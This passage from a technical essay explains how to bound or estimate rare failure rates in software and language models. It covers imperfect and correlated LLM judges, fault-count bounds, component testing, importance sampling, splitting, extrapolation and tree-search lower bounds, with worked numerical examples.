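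Repairs make the problem worse by lowering d, the probability that the oracle detects a failure. Suppose 95% of a program's failures are crashes, which the oracle always detects, and 5% are slightly wrong numbers, which it never detects. A representative sample of failures would put d at 0.95. After the developers fix all the faults that cause crashes, the program passes every test, but the wrong numbers remain and d is 0. Bertolino and Strigini describe a milder version of this effect, in which debugging first removes the faults that are easiest to find, so testing becomes less likely to reveal any that remain.

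In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (1992), Ammann, Brilliant and Knight found that missed failures need not prevent an assessor from claiming a very low failure rate. But missed failures limit the assessor's confidence in that claim unless the assessor makes very strong assumptions about the oracle, which they thought were unlikely to hold in practice. An assessor who thinks there is a 2% chance that the oracle cannot detect an important kind of failure will still have most of that doubt after a million passed tests.

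### How oracles go wrong

Automated oracles usually check conditions that a correct answer must meet but that a wrong answer may also meet. For a program that sorts a list, the obvious check is whether the output is in order. Littlewood and Strigini note that this check would miss the failure if the program lost an item. Also checking that the output contains exactly the same items as the input would catch this failure, but it makes the oracle slower.

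Another method is to write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs. If both programmers misread the specification in the same way, the outputs agree and the test passes. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making the second program as different as possible. It can be slow and simple, for example, because it doesn't have to meet the speed or memory limits that may have forced the first program's developers into a risky design.

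An oracle can also check for errors inside a program that have not yet caused a failure. Bertolino and Strigini show that this can make testing much more sensitive. If only one internal error in ten leads to a failure, and the oracle catches every internal error, then 3,000 tests with no errors detected bound the rate of internal errors at 0.001 and the failure rate at 0.0001. However, the assessor needs evidence that the one-in-ten ratio applies to faults that nobody has found.

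A judge can also raise false alarms by flagging acceptable answers as failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a model's score for both kinds of judge error, using error rates estimated from examples that people have also labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly adjusts the target failure rate. If a judge flags a share t of real failures and a share f of acceptable answers, it will flag a share f + (t − f)r of the answers from a system that just meets a target failure rate of r.

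The correction works poorly for rare failures. Suppose the target is 0.001 and the judge flags 90% of failures and 1% of acceptable answers. A perfect system would have 1% of its answers flagged, and a system that just meets the target would have 1.089%. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, a perfect system would need about 37,000 tests to have an even chance of showing that it meets the target. Having people check every flagged answer takes far less work, since there would be only about 30 in 3,000 tests. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the failures the judge missed, because nobody checks the answers it passed.

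Human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with human labels measures its agreement with the labelers. If the labelers' error rates are known, the assessor can correct for them, but only by assuming that the labelers and the judge err independently on answers of the same true quality. If both miss the same subtle failures, the judge will seem better than it is.

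### Judges that share mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so using several judges catches fewer failures than it would if their errors were independent. If three judges each missed 8% of failures independently, all three would miss only about 1 failure in 2,000.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The errors of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21. By the survey correction, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means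 that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

Adding weaker judges to a strong panel made its errors more independent and its verdicts slightly more accurate. When five open-model judges joined six stronger ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still did better, at 93.3%. On a set of safety comparisons, the same addition raised the majority's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. The three-judge panel reached only 68.0% there, and its errors were even more strongly correlated.

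*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, but differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between nine judges and 2.2.

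Different technology may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that their errors were also correlated. It could not determine whether the cause was shared training data, overly literal reading or something else.

The effect of shared errors on the bound depends on which failures the judges miss. If a panel misses a random 5% of failures, dividing the bound by 0.95 corrects for this and raises it by only about 5%. But if the panel misses 5% because it never recognises one kind of failure, its results put no limit on the rate of that kind. The average error rate is the same in both cases, and a higher effective number of judges does not rule out the second.

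The judge may also make the same mistakes as the system it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied judges that grade another model's answers by comparing them with their own. When both models give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. A developer who fixes every failure such a judge finds will be left with the mistakes the two models share.

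People can bound the rate of these hidden failures, without assuming anything about the judge, by checking randomly chosen passes. If they carefully check 300 of the 3,000 passes and find nothing wrong, those 300 are a smaller failure-free test with a better oracle, and they bound the failure rate at 1%. To reach 0.1%, people would have to check all 3,000. The judge reduces their work only if there is separate evidence that it catches the kinds of failure that matter.

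## Estimating failures too rare to appear in direct testing

Every bound so far comes from counting passes, so lowering it tenfold takes roughly ten times as many tests. Other methods use information that a count leaves out, such as the number of faults in a program, the conditions in which it tends to fail, or the probabilities that a language model assigns to its outputs. Some can estimate the rates of failures far too rare to show up in a few thousand random tests. But a safety claim needs an upper bound, and most of these methods give only an estimate, which may be too low.

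### A bound from the number of faults

Bishop's method for adjusting a bound to a new pattern of use started from N/(eT), a limit on a program's average failure rate. N is the number of faults the program began with, and T is the number of tests or hours of use since then, with each fault repaired after its first failure. Bishop and Bloomfield derived the limit in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. The worst fault is one that causes a failure about once in T tests, because testing soon exposes faults that cause failures much more often, and faults that cause them much less often add little to the failure rate. For one fault and 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.00012, about an eighth of the 0.001 that the rule of three gives. With eight faults, the two figures are almost the same.

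However, N/(eT) limits the average failure rate and is not a confidence bound. In the worst case, the fault has a 37% chance of surviving 3,000 tests and then causes a failure once in 3,000 demands. Otherwise it has been removed and the failure rate is zero. A fault that causes failures three times as often has a 5% chance of surviving, which matches the rule of three.

The bound N/(eT) applies to an average over every way the testing might have gone, including cases where the fault caused a failure and the developers removed it. If testing produced no failures, the developers removed nothing. A program that certainly started with one fault therefore still has it, and its failure rate may exceed N/(eT).

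The bound is more useful for a failure-free record when the program probably had no faults. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, allow N to be a fraction. An assessor who is 90% sure that a program is fault-free, and sure that it has at most one fault, sets N to 0.1. After 3,000 tests the bound on the average failure rate is 0.0000123, which rises only to 0.0000131 after accounting for the failure-free record. The chance of a failure in the next 3,000 demands is at most about 2.5%, compared with 50% under a uniform prior, and it cannot exceed 10% however long the program runs. The 90% needs to be justified, as any favourable prior does.

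Larger values of N have to come from other evidence, such as program size. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound on three programs written for the same task, which had 31 distinct faults between them. Most of the times to failure were at least as long as the bound predicted, but the check used a fault count an assessor would not have had in advance. The bound also assumes that developers repair a fault after a single failure. If they need d failures to find each fault, the bound rises to Nd/(eT).

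### Testing the parts instead of the whole

Testers sometimes have only one component of a system to test, as at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) show how to calculate a bound for the whole system from failure-free tests of its parts.

Suppose three computers vote on whether to shut down a reactor, and the system fails if at least two of them fail. Each has passed 1,500 tests, so each has a 95% upper bound of 0.002 on its probability of failure. If the computers failed independently, the chance that any given pair failed together would be at most 0.002², and adding up the three pairs would give a bound of 0.000012 for the system.

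But the programs may contain the same mistake, so Bishop and Povyakalo consider the worst case, in which two computers fail on exactly the same demands. If that happens on a fraction q of demands, the two computers pass their n₁ and n₂ separate tests with probability (1 − q)^(n₁ + n₂). The 95% bound is therefore about

3/(n₁ + n₂)

or 0.001 in the example, some 80 times higher than the figure based on independence.

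For other designs, the assessor lists the smallest combinations of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, adds up the tests of the components in each combination, and divides 3 by the smallest total to get the bound. If each component can make the system fail on its own, the component with the fewest tests determines the bound.

The result is a valid upper confidence bound, but it took 4,500 tests across the three computers, and 3,000 tests of the whole system would have given the same bound. Each component's tests must still be independent and resemble the demands it would receive in the complete system. Faults in the voting or in the connections between components need separate evidence.

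### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* concentrates the tests where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ f(d) × P(d)/Q(d)

The sum runs over the n tests. P(d) is the probability of demand d in real use, Q(d) is its probability in the tests, and f(d) is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it passed. The ratio P(d)/Q(d) is the *weight* of the test.

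Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to a booking system concerns 29 February, and the system fails on 10% of these and on no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so it has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A tester who suspects a problem with leap years could instead run 500 tests for 29 February and 500 for other dates. About 50 would fail. Requests for 29 February are 500 times as common in these tests as in real use, so each failure is given a weight of 1/500. With 50 failures, the estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/500) / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate.

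The standard error is about 14% of the failure rate. Random testing would need about 526,000 tests to be as precise.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the booking system also fails whenever a customer's name mixes two alphabets, which happens in 1 request in 2,000. The true failure rate is now 0.0006, but the tester doesn't know about the second fault. There is a 78% chance that none of the 500 tests for other dates includes such a name. In that case, the estimate is still about 0.0001, with an apparent standard error of 14%, although the true rate is six times as high.

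If one of these names does turn up, the estimate is too high instead. Requests for other dates are half as common in the tests as in real use, so this failure has a weight of 2 and adds 0.002 to the estimate. The total of 0.0021 is more than three times the true rate. Over many repetitions the estimates would average to the true rate, but almost none would be close to it.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. Importance sampling is correct on average only if the tests can include every demand on which the system might fail. For example, a tester who ran all 1,000 tests on 29 February would miss the problem with names. If the tester ran them all on a harmless date instead, they would report a failure rate of zero.

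In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models would choose a particular token (a word or word fragment) as the most likely continuation of a random input. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations, and both methods beat random sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the problem for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced them, so it estimated zero. The activation method avoids zeros by splitting each of n recorded activations into two parts and recombining the parts in all n² ways. This treats the parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and the method tended to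 overestimate. They note that overestimates may be preferable when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. However, a tendency to overestimate does not provide an upper bound, because nothing limits how often or how far an estimate falls short.

### Failures concentrated in a few inputs

Importance sampling saves the most tests when a few conditions account for most failures. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in several school mathematics problems besides the one about juggling balls. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the proportion of water was 1. On another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

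Kim and colleagues used this pattern to design an adaptive sampler. It starts by choosing every value equally often. After each of ten rounds, it shifts towards the values that appeared in failed tests. Between 10% and 50% of the final tests still come from the original distribution, which keeps any one weight from becoming very large.

With this method, they measured failure rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, mostly with standard errors of around 1% of the rate. This was precise enough to distinguish models that all scored above 99.9%. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time. In the best case, the sampler needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling. Most reductions were less than tenfold, and there was almost no reduction where failures were common and spread over many values.

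The experiment suited the method unusually well because each problem had a short list of variables with known probabilities and a correct answer that was easy to calculate. The failure rates also apply to a majority vote over several answers, whereas users normally see a single answer. Kim and colleagues checked their confidence intervals against a billion simulated tests. They reported only settings in which 98% to 100% of the nominal 99% intervals contained the true rate, a selection that an assessor can't make without already knowing that rate.

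The sampler also learns only from failures, so a round without any leaves it unchanged. When a model never failed on a problem in a million tests, Kim and colleagues went back to the Clopper–Pearson limit of about 5 in a million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the answers to a single prompt. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, most estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with direct counts from 10,000. This agreement supports the method for rates down to about 1 in 10,000. At lower rates, 10,000 samples would usually contain no failures, so a direct count couldn't confirm the estimate.

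### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another approach breaks a very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. If a system must pass through six stages to fail, and the chance of moving on is 1 in 10 at each stage, the failure rate is 1 in a million. Testers can estimate each chance with a few hundred runs, provided they can start the runs for each stage from the points where earlier runs reached it.

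Parulekar and Liu use this method, called *splitting*, on a model's internal activations. They generate new activations from a fitted approximation of the real ones, so the estimate depends on how good that approximation is.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to partly written answers. Suppose a model has begun four answers, each representing a quarter of the total probability, and one seems to be heading towards a failure. The method replaces that answer with two copies, each representing an eighth, and replaces the other three with two drawn from among them, each representing three-eighths. The model then continues all four at random, so the copies can develop differently. After several rounds, the estimated failure rate is the total probability that the failed answers represent.

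Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how testers group the partial answers. Their main test used a small model that writes children's stories and counted a story as a failure if a classifier rated it toxic. About a million ordinary samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000, based on only 13 failures. Each weighted run used 14,336 samples, and the same number of ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

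The best groupings gave average estimates within about 5% of the reference rate. But the standard deviation between runs was about 1.6 times the average, so a single estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. By one calculation, these groupings required half as many samples as ordinary testing, while grouping by the classifier's score alone required more than ordinary testing.

With random groupings, an estimate can be correct on average but far off in a single run. About 91% of those runs gave an estimate of zero, and the rest averaged about 20 times the reference rate. An assessor who made only one run would probably conclude that the failure never happens.

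One advantage of the method is that the model generates every continuation in its usual way. In another test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a failure after collecting the samples. Two other methods, whose samplers were tuned to the original definition, underestimated the new failure rate by about 60%. The weighted estimates were within 15% of it.

### Extrapolating from more frequent failures

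If testers can vary a system so that it fails more often, they can measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate to normal conditions. Suppose a dial makes failures more frequent as it turns from 0, the system's normal setting, to 4. If the failure rate is 10% at setting 4 and 1% at setting 3, and each further step down also divides it by ten, the rate at setting 0 is 1 in 100,000. But if each of the last two steps divides it by only five, the rate at setting 0 is four times higher. Testers can't distinguish these cases using only results from settings 3 and 4.

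*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* uses such a trend for language models, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate at several settings. It describes the straight line as an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one setting of the dial. They use the model's token probabilities to calculate how much more or less likely each failed output would become if they moved the dial slightly. The average of these changes gives the slope of the line. They chose the setting without labelling any outputs, then checked 1,024 outputs at that setting for failures.

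The method was tested on versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write more secure code. For the 41 failure rates where direct testing had found at least five failures, 37 of the method's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. This is impressive, since the direct counts sometimes took 100,000 outputs or more. But the comparison leaves out the rates that were too low for direct testing to measure, where the method would be most useful.

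One of the four misses was at the lowest rate among the longer programs, where direct testing found 8 failures in 100,000 outputs and the extrapolation gave about 1. All eight failed programs used the secure function that the training had taught, but they failed the security test because they did not handle one kind of error. The training was meant to prevent a different failure.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same altered outputs, and the results clearly show under-coverage. For one task, the direct failure rate was about 1.2 in 10,000, but the reweighted estimate was 77 times lower, and the upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the direct rate. None of the failed programs in the direct count had appeared among the altered model's failures, so the error could not be detected from the sample. Extrapolation overestimated the same rate by only 31%.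 When the altered model produced nearly all the relevant failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate. An assessor can't tell which case applies without the direct count that these methods are meant to avoid.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates over the number of queries instead. It measures the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which provides information even if the behaviour never appears in the sample. It then converts p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that for the highest scores

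ln(share of queries that score above s) = as + b

This straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The ten highest scores determine a and b. To forecast the worst query out of 90,000, the assessor finds the score at which the share on the left is 1 in 90,000.

Forecasts of misuse that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 predicted the worst query's probability to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, this figure fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. An assessor therefore can't treat a forecast as an upper bound. The study also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, but people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

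### Guaranteed lower bounds

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the failure rate for a single prompt, with no margin of error. They treat all possible answers to the prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The model gives the probability of each branch, so multiplying these along a path gives the exact probability of the answer so far. They search for paths that end in a failure and add up the probabilities of those they find. Any failures the search misses would only add to this total, so the true failure rate is at least this high.

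In one experiment, the search gave a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million on the failure rate. Ordinary sampling with the same number of generated tokens found no failures, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval had an upper limit of 4.9%, about 80,000 times the search's lower bound. In other settings the lower bound was 10⁻¹⁴ or less, too small to matter in practice.

The search can't easily provide an upper bound too, because it would have to show that most of the tree is safe. Suppose a safe answer has 128 tokens, and each has a 90% chance of following the ones before it. The whole answer has a probability of only about 1.4 in a million, so finding it barely reduces the part of the tree that might contain failures.

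A lower bound on the failure rate can disprove a safety claim. If the bound is above the target, the system misses the target for that prompt, as long as the oracle is right about the failures. A bound below the target does not settle whether the system meets it, because the search may have missed larger failures.

### How the assumptions differ from those of 3/n

The rule of three needs independent tests that match real use, but it assumes nothing about where the failures are or how to make the system fail more often. Methods that need fewer tests generally add such an assumption, and they all still depend on an oracle that recognises the failures.

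| Method | Result | Main assumption | Effect on the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Upper confidence bound | Tests are independent and match real use | 300,000 passes for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
| N/(eT) | Upper limit on an average rate | N is not too low, and developers repair every fault found | About N/8 of the rule-of-three number |
| Component tests | Upper confidence bound | The system fails only through known combinations of components | No saving |
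| Importance sampling | Estimate | The sampler reaches every important kind of failure | Up to 156 times fewer in the mathematics problems |
| Weighted ensemble | Estimate | Early signs of failure guide the sampling well | About half as many at best in the story test |
| Extrapolation over settings | Estimate | The trend continues to the normal setting | About 1,000 checked outputs, plus unchecked ones |
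| Forecasting over queries | Estimate of the worst query | The largest probabilities follow the expected curve | Forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries |
| Tree search | Lower bound for one prompt | The model's probabilities are available | Cannot replace tests for an upper bound |

Independence is usually the easier assumption to meet with a language model, because testers can start each run afresh. It is much harder to show that a trend continues or that a search has missed nothing important. Most of the studies of single prompts also leave out variation between prompts, so a claim about all uses of a model would still need a representative sample of prompts.

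An assessor can combine importance sampling with ordinary testing to get a true upper bound. Suppose that in the booking example, 100 of 1,000 tests for 29 February fail, and all 3,000 tests for other dates pass. If the assessor allows a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two bounds, the failure rate is at most about 12% for 29 February and 0.00123 for other dates. Since 29 February makes up 1 in 1,000 requests, it contributes at most 0.00012, which brings the overall bound to about 0.00135. More than 90% of this bound comes from the dates on which nothing failed, so only more tests of those dates, or other evidence about them, can reduce it much.
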